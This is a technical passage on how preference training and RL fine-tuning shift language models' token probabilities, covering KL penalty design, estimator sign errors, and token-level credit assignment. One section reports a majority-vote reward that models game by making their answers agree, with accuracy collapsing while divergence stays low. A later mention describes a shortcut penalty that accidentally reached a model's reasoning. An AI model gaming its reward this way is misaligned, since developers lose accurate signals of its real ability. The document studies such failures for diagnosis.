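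- Subtracting half of its effect on the logits of the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Blocking only the unwanted token left 22% degenerate, because another token took its place.

Ordinary DPO also produced an offset, but no collapse. The table compares loss functions used to train Llama-2-7B on the same general-purpose preference pairs. Dose is the offset's boost to a candidate token divided by the original model's lead for its first choice, so a value above 1 means the offset can override that choice. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's sample higher than the original's.

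| Loss | Training length | Offset length | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | standard | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters | standard | 65 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters | three times | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | standard | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | three times | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token ranking loss still left 99% of samples degenerate, so the reference model is not what kept DPO from collapsing. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap at which each loss's gradient nearly vanishes, which is about 42 nats per token for their ranking loss, 2.4 for SimPO and 0.3 for DPO, which spreads its margin over the whole response. This cannot be the complete explanation, because they also lowered DPO's $\beta$ as far as 0.0003, which by their formula raises the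 gap to about 92 nats, and the dose still did not exceed 1.

An offset can arise without preference training. SFT on the chosen driving responses produced an offset of length 56 but raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, so the offset's direction matters more than its length.

The collapses involve an unusual loss with a very weak $\beta$, and most runs began from base models without the customary SFT stage. SimPO with its published settings, starting from a public SFT checkpoint, did not collapse, but it got worse with longer training. A reward model scored the trained model's samples higher than the checkpoint's on 63% of prompts after the standard training length, but on only 34% after three times as long. Meanwhile, the trained model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 67% to 75%.

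### Signs to watch during training

The SimPO run shows that the margin and the ranking accuracy can both look good while the text deteriorates. Across 17 runs from Llama-2, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. This does not mean that more accurate ranking harms a model, because much of the correlation comes from differences between losses. Models trained with DPO, for example, ranked responses less accurately than most but wrote better ones. There is also no fixed safe limit for the margin, since the level at which one token began to take over was 13–27 nats in one model and 44–59 in another.

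Developers should therefore log the absolute log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately. Splitting them at the first word where the two responses differ makes them more informative. With DPO, a large change before that word must come from other pairs or from shared parameters, while entanglement predicts a gain at the word itself and a fall after it. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is common and often harmless, since DPO regularly improves general instruction following, as Razin and colleagues note. But it is a reason to check which responses are gaining probability.

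Computing the offset requires only the reference model, a checkpoint and a fixed set of responses. Li and colleagues used 80 responses. Multiplying the average shift by the output matrix gives its effect on every token's logit. In seven of the nine models they followed closely, the token that later took over was among the eight largest entries up to 1,200 steps before it did so. They found this by looking back at finished runs, so nobody knows yet how many false alarms this method would raise.

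Sampled text remains the most direct check, but counting repeated phrases is not enough, because SimPO's bad samples at the standard length were often strings of unrelated words. Scoring the samples with the reference model, which assigns such strings very low probability, catches them. Some collapses appeared only after the answer had ended, so a few samples should run past the usual stopping point. When training targets a particular behaviour, such as refusing unsafe requests, developers should measure that behaviour in the samples at every checkpoint. Someone watching only the margin would have seen it keep improving while the refusal rate fell by more than half.

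## Setting the KL penalty

A KL penalty limits drift during training, whereas logs and samples only show drift that has already begun. To set up the penalty, a developer chooses the reference model, the direction of the divergence, the formula that estimates it, where the penalty enters the update, and the strength $\beta$. Some combinations of these choices fail to pull the policy back toward the reference model, and one can push it further away.

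### The reference model and the direction

Most developers keep the same reference model for the whole run. Some replace it with a recent checkpoint at regular intervals so that a long run can keep improving. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that such resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty. But a reset makes all earlier drift part of the new reference, so the penalty no longer counteracts it. The logged divergence then covers only the time since the last reset, and developers need the original model to measure the total.

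The direction of the divergence determines which model's probabilities weight the average. The penalty derived earlier, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is policy-weighted, and the alternative, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, is reference-weighted. The usual names are unreliable because Shah and colleagues call the policy-weighted version "reverse KL", while Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use that name for the reference-weighted version.

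The reference-weighted divergence grows without limit as the policy abandons a token that the reference model uses, so it resists certainty. For a single choice with rewards $r(v)$, its best policy is

$$\pi^*(v) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}{\lambda - r(v)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies both versions to the question about Australia, where the reference model names Canberra 60% of the time and uses each opener half the time.

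| Trained probability | Policy-weighted | Reference-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", $\beta = 1$ | 80% | 77% |
| "Canberra", $\beta = 0.1$ | over 99.99% | 96% |
| "Certainly" with a bonus of 0.05, $\beta = 0.01$ | 99.3% | 91% |

At the same $\beta$, the reference-weighted penalty contains the unwanted opener better, but it also leaves the model naming Sydney 4% of the time.

The proof in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) is a weak reason to prefer one KL direction for a penalty, although direction is sometimes credited with preventing forgetting. The paper represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves and proves that fitting new data alone, as SFT does, drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while minimizing a policy-weighted divergence from a mixture of old and new preserves it. But only the second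 objective includes the old behaviour in its target. In the paper's simplest case, where the two behaviours never overlap, its formulas give the correct share in either direction once the target includes both.

### Estimators that pull the wrong way

Comparing the whole vocabulary at every position is expensive, so implementations usually estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators are

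$$K_1 = -\log q, \qquad K_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

Suppose training has raised the probability of "Certainly" from 50% to 90%, and "Sure" has the remaining 10%. $K_1$ is 0.59 when the policy samples "Certainly" and −1.61 when it samples "Sure". $K_3$ is 0.14 for "Certainly" and 2.39 for "Sure". Weighted by these probabilities, both estimators average 0.37 nats, the correct policy-weighted divergence. $K_3$ is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

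The developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that it becomes part of the advantage, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that differentiating an accurate estimate does not generally give an accurate gradient. When the policy changes, the estimate for each sampled token changes, but so does the frequency with which the policy samples that token. The full gradient of an estimator $k$ contains both effects:

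$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For $K_1$ the first term averages to zero, so $K_1$ adds only noise in the loss and belongs in the reward. $K_3$ needs both terms. The table shows the average push on the logit of "Certainly" at 90%, before multiplying by $\beta$, next to what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models on mathematics.

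| Estimator and place | Push on "Certainly" | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | −0.20 (correct) | stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | +0.20 | partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | −0.40 | stable |

The third row has the wrong sign because $K_3$ is large for "Sure", which the policy now writes less often than the reference model does. Subtracting $K_3$ from the reward therefore penalizes responses that begin with "Sure" and makes them even rarer. The fourth row, the usual choice in GRPO, has the gradient of the reference-weighted divergence. A developer who chose $K_3$ for the loss has therefore also changed the direction of the penalty, perhaps without knowing it.

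The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. Putting $K_1$ in the reward gave better models than the other stable option. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the models trained this way scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the scores were 16% and 4% higher.

The same $\beta$ can give penalties of different strengths, however. In the example, $K_3$ in the loss pulls twice as hard, and lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores with both options, so part of the advantage may come from a weaker pull. Tang and Munos compared the two at equal divergence and found that they earned about the same reward when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics. $K_3$ in the loss did much worse, making little progress, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter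 model to match one with 70 billion parameters, starting far from the target.

A per-token loss also ignores a token's effect on later penalties. If "Certainly" leads into a style that the reference model would rarely use, a penalty in the reward counts this against "Certainly", while a per-token loss does not. But a penalty in the reward is noisier, because in its plain version every token receives the penalty for the whole response. Whole-response rewards have the same credit assignment problem. A token cannot affect the penalties on earlier tokens, so Tang and Munos drop those from its share, which made their 8-billion-parameter model approach the larger one faster.

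### How strong a given beta is

The penalty strength $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets each nat of KL divergence. One point of reward offsets 20 nats at $\beta = 0.05$ and 1,000 nats at $\beta = 0.001$. This tradeoff also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within a group, so when the penalty is in the loss, a group with a standard deviation of 0.1 has its reward multiplied by ten while the penalty stays the same. A value of $\beta$ copied from another recipe may therefore be much weaker or stronger than expected.

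A weak penalty does little to keep untargeted tokens from drifting. At $\beta = 0.001$, the correct pull on "Certainly" at 90% is 0.0002 per update. The noise from 128 groups of 16 responses is about 0.003, by the calculation used earlier for random pushes. Because only the pull is steady, it would eventually add up to as much as the accumulated noise. That would take roughly 250 updates, and many runs are not much longer.

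### Where the nats go

The whole-response divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each position, by the chain rule used earlier to derive the best policy, so it does not show where the policy changed. A total of 10 nats could come from 0.02 nats on each of 500 tokens or from 5 nats on each of two tokens. In the first case, the policy might have shifted 500 even choices between two wordings to 60/40. In the second, it might now always write two words that the reference model would each have written less than 1% of the time. The average per token in a 500-token response is 0.02 nats in both cases, so they would look the same in the usual training log.

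A short habit therefore adds little to the KL penalty. If a phrase's frequency rises from 1 in 1,000 responses to 7 in 1,000, and each response has one place where it could appear, the divergence is 0.008 nats per response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point of reward.

The same arithmetic favours short changes over long ones when either would earn the reward. Suppose a model could raise its score either by reworking 500 tokens of reasoning at 0.02 nats each, or by becoming certain of an answer it already gives 60% of the time. The first change adds 10 nats of KL divergence and the second adds 0.51. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.026 points of reward. This asymmetry helps a developer who only wants to replace "Sydney" with "Canberra", but it is harmful when the reasoning needs to improve.

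An accurate checker limits the harm, because a model cannot become certain of the right answer to a new problem without working it out. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a reward without this protection. The model samples eight answers to a problem, and each one that matches the most common answer is rewarded, whether or not that answer is correct. The model can then raise its score by making its answers agree. Ye and colleagues argue that a per-token KL penalty steers the model toward this shortcut, because changing the reasoning is penalized at many tokens and changing the answer at only a few.

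Under majority voting, the KL divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. The model eventually gave the same answer to different problems. In longer runs, accuracy fell to nearly zero while the overall divergence stayed low, so a developer watching only the total would have had little warning. Training remained stable when the answer tokens were masked out of the loss.

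This is good evidence about where the change happened, but not that the penalty caused it to happen there. The main experiments all used $\beta = 0.005$, and a reward for agreement would affect the answer tokens even without a penalty. Repeating the run at several penalty strengths, including zero, would test the argument by showing whether the answer's share of the divergence rises with $\beta$.

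Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about self-correction in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. They divide a response into attempts, each consisting of reasoning and a candidate answer, and decisions to stop or try again. The penalty on an attempt grows with its length, while the penalty on a decision stays roughly constant. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves the model freer to change how it makes these decisions than how it writes solutions.

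Their experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either reinforcement learning or SFT on examples with self-correction. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the reinforcement learning model was right 90% of the time and the SFT model 49%. With nine-digit numbers, their accuracy fell to 34% and 0%. The reinforcement learning model still rejected roughly half of its wrong answers on the harder problems, while the SFT model rejected almost none. These results fit the argument, but they compare two training methods, and the main experiments do not vary the KL penalty.

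The theorem adds up the KL penalty over an attempt, but the penalty is no stronger on any single token in a long attempt than on a decision. The reward's update also acts on each of those tokens. Length therefore matters only when many tokens have to change together to earn the same reward.

### Penalties that vary by token

A developer who knew which tokens to hold still could give each position its own strength $\beta_t$. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, do this for preference training. They define a token's credit as $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, so a credit of 2 means half the usual penalty. With $a_t$ again standing for the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model, the loss becomes

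$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\sum_t c_t^w a_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l a_t^l\right]\right)$$

Ordinary DPO sets every credit to 1. The loss only approximates a true per-token penalty, because some terms that cancel in DPO no longer cancel exactly.

Se-DPO gives more credit to tokens whose log-probabilities have already moved far, on the theory that these carry most of the preference. It also considers the reference model's uncertainty at each position, because movement is a noisier signal where the model is uncertain. After a short warm-up, a small network combines the two measurements at every step, and the credits in each response average 1. The credits need updating because the important tokens change during training. Only about a third of the tokens with the highest credit early in training were still in that group at the end.

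The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tests in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. The first two columns are win rates against older versions of GPT-4.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Credits fixed after warm-up | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

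The gains on the first two tests are large, but the MT-Bench score fell below the untrained model's for unknown reasons. These tests also do not measure drift on untargeted tokens, and the method could make that drift worse. It cannot distinguish a word whose probability shifted by accident from one that shifted because annotators preferred it, so it loosens the penalty on both. Normalizing the credits separately in each response also undoes a useful property of DPO, which is that the gradients for tokens in a shared opening cancel. Such a token gets the same raw credit in both responses, but dividing by two different averages makes its weights unequal.

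Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use a different rule, because their aim is to shorten reasoning. They compare each token's log-probability with the average for its response and mark the passages where the model was most confident as core. The rest count as redundant. For a response of length $T$ and a length limit $L$, the penalty is

$$\beta_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the token is redundant and } T > L \\ \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

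The method also lowers the probability of redundant tokens in overlong responses. It keeps tokens classified as important close to the reference model and lets the others move away from it, whereas Se-DPO lets the tokens it classifies as important move away.

With selective anchoring, Qwen3-8B used 1,476 tokens per answer on four mathematics benchmarks instead of 6,252, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. Part of the accuracy gain may come from fewer answers hitting the 8,192-token limit. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO and the new method both reached 42.3% accuracy, but GRPO used 4,461 tokens and the new method used 2,023. The method releases the penalty and adds the extra push together, so these results do not show how much the change in the penalty contributed.

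Confidence is also an imperfect guide to value. Zeng and colleagues found that, in one response, an early "Wait" with a high score led to a useful correction, while later ones with low scores led to needless rechecking. But they warn that useful corrections can also score low, that a model can be confident in a repeated mistake, and that the link between confidence and correctness can reverse after a different kind of training.

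The earlier derivation suggests another rule, which neither method uses. Tokens that do not affect the chance of success should keep their reference probabilities, so the penalty could be much stronger there without reducing reward. Applying this rule would require the influence estimates described earlier, which are practical to compute only for some positions. Even a perfect rule would allow drift on other prompts through shared parameters, because the penalty normally covers only responses to training prompts. In the goblin experiments, a KL penalty under the default prompt prevented most of the habit's spread to other prompts, so the choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of tokens.

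### Whether to drop the penalty

The argument for omitting the penalty, as DAPO does, is that a model learning much longer reasoning must move far from its starting point, and the penalty discourages all of that movement. The penalty also requires running a second model over every response. Shah and colleagues' results partly support omitting it, since scores fell as $\beta$ rose, even on science questions outside the training task. But their lowest nonzero $\beta$, 0.05, is 50 times the value used for *Euston*.

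Their strongest evidence for keeping a penalty comes from asynchronous training, in which an older copy of the policy generates responses while the current one continues to learn. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on an arithmetic puzzle, using three levels of delay. Runs without a penalty were unstable, while $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss both kept training stable at $\beta = 0.005$. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics.

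The KL penalty can help with stability and, separately, with limiting drift. For drift, the main reason to keep it is that it pulls token probabilities shifted by noise back toward the reference model. This matters more with a learned reward model, which may slightly reward incidental features. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't reward those features, so dropping the penalty is easier to justify in that case, provided the developer measures drift directly. Whether a low divergence on the training task also means less forgetting is a separate question.

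A developer can test whether the penalty reduces drift in a particular run by training at several KL penalty strengths, including zero, and comparing checkpoints that earn the same reward. Comparing checkpoints from the same step would be misleading, since the penalized model may have drifted less only because it has learned less.

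## Giving the reward to the span that earned it

A KL penalty limits useful changes as well as accidental ones. Developers can instead assign more of the reward to the tokens that earned it and less to the others. To do this, they first have to find those tokens. Annotators can mark them, which takes the most human work, or an algorithm can infer them from the reward model, the checker's information or the policy's predictions.

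### People mark the spans

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had people mark errors in answers that a small model, T5-large, wrote from supplied passages. Annotators highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text as one kind of error and claims that the passages did not support as another. They noted missing information as a third kind, which applies to the whole answer. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind.

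During PPO training, the relevance model gives +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, the factual model does so after each full sentence, and the completeness model scores the finished answer. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive at or after it. A false sentence therefore no longer lowers the advantage of correct sentences after it, although it can still lower the advantage of those before it.

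Two workers annotated each of 300 answers. They rarely chose the same span boundaries, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, since roughly half of the sentence parts in the training data had one of these errors. The workers also agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore attached rewards to sentences and their parts rather than to exact spans. Marking one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers in pairs.

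The comparison model was the same starting model trained on the workers' pairwise preferences. In a human evaluation on 200 questions, the model trained with span rewards made fewer errors of both marked kinds. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant or repetitive than before training. On overall quality, the model with span rewards won on 61 questions and lost on 49, a difference that could be due to chance. The span rewards were unreliable, since the relevance model classified only 70% of sentence parts correctly and the factual model 78% of sentences.

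*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses highlights to create preference pairs. Annotators read pairs of answers to difficult questions about documents, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons and chose the better answer. The data covers 277 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. The same model then rewrote one disliked span at a time, from left to right. Each pair has a new version as the chosen response and the version before it as the rejected one.

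Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on exact spans. Nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator who left a span unmarked may still have agreed with the criticism, but one person's highlights are clearly an incomplete record of what matters. Highlighting added little time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 when they only chose the better one.

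The table shows how human judges rated models trained on different kinds of pairs. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a larger lead means a higher expected win rate.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
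| Adjacent versions, a subset | 277 | 1620 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model's 169-point lead over the model trained on ordinary ranked pairs means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points. The differences among the models trained on edits could all be due to chance. Those models also started from a version that had already learned to imitate the final rewrites, and they used a different loss from the model trained on ranked pairs, so the edits were not the only difference.

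Even when two responses differ in only one span, DPO can affect more than that span, because the text they share after the edit can make both responses less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO on such pairs could make the model degenerate catastrophically. They got their best results from APO-down, a related loss better suited to such similar responses.

A language model can make the edits without any highlights. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 improve the less preferred answer in each pair with as few changes as possible. They used the edits to train a reward model that scores every token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these scores won 51.6% of comparisons against a fixed reference model, while standard PPO won 46.5%. Using the same edited pairs with an ordinary whole-response reward gave 51.2%,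 so nearly all the gain came from clearer comparisons rather than token-level credit. Claude also judged the answers, so it may have favoured edits by a related model.

### Dividing up a reward model's score

Developers who have a reward model can test how each part of a response affects its score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. It blanks out different combinations of words, phrases or sentences, scores what remains, and averages how much each part adds. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for "Canberra" and 0.05 for "Certainly", whatever the other words are. The Shapley values are then 1 and 0.05, and all other words get zero.

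Finer credit can reduce sampling noise, but it reproduces the reward model's preferences, including the mistaken ones. In this example, if the reward model favours "Certainly", dividing its score gives the bonus directly to the opener, so the model may learn the unwanted habit faster.

The parts' shares add up to the original score, which Cao and colleagues use to prove that the best policy stays the same. Practical training may not follow the same objective exactly, because a Shapley value computed on the finished text can depend on later words. If a later "not" turns an earlier compliment into a criticism, the compliment's share falls, but PPO does not count that drop against "not", because "not" came after the compliment.

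Exact Shapley values require scoring every possible combination of parts, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation. Other methods are cheaper:

- In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen and colleagues delete up to three words from each sentence, one at a time, and measure how the score changes. They combine the resulting token weights with the ordinary shared advantage so that extreme weights do not dominate the update.
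- *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates the effect of replacing each token with an empty one from the reward model's gradient, which avoids scoring each altered version.
- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) estimates whether GRPO's update to each token would raise the reward, and gives more of the advantage to tokens where the predicted gain is larger.

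Methods that score incomplete text need a reward model that gives useful scores for it. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, a program that checks only the final answer cannot do this.

### Replaying a response with and without a checker's information

MRTPO, Zhai and colleagues' method, works with such programs because it uses changes in the policy's predictions instead of changes in the score. They designed it for training with several checkers at once. For example, in text-to-SQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, one checker tests the format, another tests whether the query runs, and a third compares its result with that of a reference query.

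1. The policy writes a group of responses, and each checker scores them. Standardizing each checker's scores separately within the group gives every response one advantage per checker.
2. The developer writes each checker's information as text, such as the required format, the database's error message or the reference query.
3. The policy reads its own response again by teacher forcing, after two different prompts. One includes all the checkers' information, and the other leaves out the information of checker $k$.
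4. At each token $t$, the method computes the JS divergence between the two predictions, divides it by $\log 2$ and takes the square root. The result is a relevance score $q_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1.
5. Each token's weight for that checker is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

6. The method multiplies the checker's advantage by this weight, then adds the results for all checkers.

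Here $\bar q_k$ is the average relevance score over the response, and $\alpha$ is the share of the advantage distributed according to relevance. Zhai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in their main experiments. The ratio $q_{k,t}/\bar q_k$ averages 1 over the response, so the weights do too. They therefore redistribute credit within the response without changing its total.

Suppose a response consists of an opening tag, "Certainly", "Sydney" and a closing tag. It passes the format check, with an advantage of +1, but fails the fact check, with an advantage of −1. The relevance scores in the table are invented and average 0.2 for each checker.

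| Token | Format relevance | Format weight | Fact relevance | Fact weight | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| "Certainly" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.25 | −1.75 |
| Closing tag | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |

With uniform credit, the two advantages would cancel at every token, and the model would learn nothing from this response. MRTPO instead rewards the tags and penalizes the wrong city.

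At $\alpha = 0.5$, every token keeps at least half of each checker's advantage, so none drops out of the loss and the opener still gets a small push. With a single reward, the random push on an irrelevant token would be at best half as large. Developers could get the same reduction with ordinary GRPO by using four times as many samples.

The fairest comparison is with GDPO, a GRPO variant that computes the same separate advantages but spreads them evenly across the whole response. The text-to-SQL figures are the percentages of queries that returned the right result, averaged over six test sets. IFBench measures how often a response meets every constraint in its prompt, and its constraints did not appear in training.

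| Model and task | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, text-to-SQL | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, text-to-SQL | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 35.7 | 36.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 35.9 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The text-to-SQL gain is clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, but for the smaller one it is within the variation between GDPO's three runs. Results on other instruction-following tests were less consistent, and on one of them Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.8 points lower than with GDPO. In tool calling, 97% of the model's responses had the required format after 10 steps, compared with 2% under GDPO, but the two methods ended with similar accuracy.

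Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered the larger text-to-SQL model's score from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's. This is good evidence that the gain depends on which tokens receive the credit. The extra replays made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether the relevance scores are concentrated in the judged span. Some instruction checkers read a known part of the response, such as a required closing phrase. For constraints that Qwen2.5-7B had satisfied, this part contained 10% of the tokens and 28% of the total relevance. By the weight formula, tokens in the judged span would get an average weight of about 1.9, and those outside it about 0.9, or roughly 90% of the credit they would have had under uniform assignment. Some of that credit may be warranted, since the rest of the response may need to lead up to the phrase, but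 the redistribution is milder than the example suggests.

The method also needs information that a developer can write down and that changes the policy's predictions, so it cannot locate a reward for length, for example. Zhai and colleagues have not tested it with language models as judges.

### Wrong tokens in right answers

A correct final answer can follow a calculation error that the model later fixed, or a stray word that did no harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in such errors that received positive credit. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in responses with positive advantages during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The count ranged from 1,942 to 3,119 tokens across the checkpoints. This shows that the problem persisted, but not how common it was, which would require the total number of tokens.

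Training can make an error less common overall even if the error gets positive credit in some responses. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a certain mistake. If each response scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the average score is subtracted, the mistake gets +0.4 in successful responses and −0.6 in failed ones. Its average advantage is $0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = -0.3$, so training discourages it. An error that does not affect success has an average advantage of zero, but it can still become more common by chance.

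Lou and colleagues' remedy, TACO, uses the policy's own probabilities to identify suspicious tokens. Let $p$ be the probability of the sampled token and $H$ the entropy of the policy's prediction at that position, in nats. The risk score and weight, with their default settings, are

$$r = -\log p - H - 4.6, \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.9\,(1 - e^{-r}) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

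A token with a probability of 0.1% gets a weight of about 0.2 if the entropy is 0.1, meaning the policy put almost all its probability on another token. If the entropy is 3, many continuations were plausible, and the token keeps its full weight. TACO applies these weights only to positive advantages.

Across four models, TACO raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO. It reduced the credit of about 1.9% of the tokens with positive advantages. In a test on the smallest model, it reached 31.7%, compared with 27.0% when randomly chosen tokens received the same kind of reduction. Selecting improbable tokens therefore helped, although an improbable token is not necessarily an error.

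Reducing only positive credit also causes drift of its own. A rare token that has no effect on a 60% success rate would normally have an average advantage of zero. With a weight of 0.2 on its positive side, the average becomes $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = -0.19$. TACO therefore discourages unusual wording even when it is harmless, and more samples will not remove this bias. The trained models had lower entropy than those trained with the other methods, which is consistent with this bias, though other causes could contribute.

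### Does finer credit reduce drift?

These studies mostly report task scores, which do not measure how much the model's predictions changed on untargeted tokens. A direct test would train models with uniform and redistributed credit, then compare their divergence on tokens outside the judged span at the same reward. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector. They either scored the finished text once or rewarded the change in toxicity after each sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single score, apart from a constant, but each is given at the sentence where toxicity changed. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose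 from 9.58 to 11.75 with the single score but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards, even though the sentence-reward run used a KL penalty only a third as strong. This suggests that sentence rewards did less damage to ordinary wording, but perplexity does not show which tokens changed, and bland text also has low perplexity.

When Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to write positive film reviews, SCAR also reached higher rewards than ordinary training at the same total KL divergence. This is evidence of more efficient training, but we can't tell from the total whether the openers and stock phrases stayed the same.

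Redistributing credit can itself change a model's habits. In the smaller text-to-SQL model, responses were 40% shorter with MRTPO than with GDPO. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to weaker rewards for reasoning that does not affect the query. Shorter reasoning may be desirable in this task, but no checker rewarded it, and they do not test whether the change affects other tasks.

Some token-level methods let low-credit tokens change more. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) strengthens the KL penalty on important tokens to prevent overoptimization and weakens it on unimportant ones. An unimportant token therefore receives less direct reward but is also less protected from changes caused by noise and shared parameters. In an exploratory experiment, *Sparse but Critical* gives larger advantages to tokens whose distributions have already changed substantially.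 Like Se-DPO, this could strengthen accidental changes as well as useful ones.

Finer credit also depends on software that applies each reward to the right tokens. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts reach a model's written reasoning. Logging how much of each reward or penalty reaches each part of a response would help developers catch such mistakes early.

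## Masking tokens out of the loss

Redistributing credit usually leaves every token with some share of the reward. A developer can go further and use a token mask to remove chosen tokens from the loss. In DPO, the mask gives each token a weight $z_t$ of 0 or 1, and the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t z_t^w a_t^w - \sum_t z_t^l a_t^l\right]$$

where $a_t$ is again the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model. In the earlier example with Canberra and Sydney, DPO pushed down the full stop after the city, and 14 such tokens were enough to make the whole chosen response less likely. Masking them removes this push, so the chosen response keeps the gain from "Canberra".

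### What a mask leaves in place

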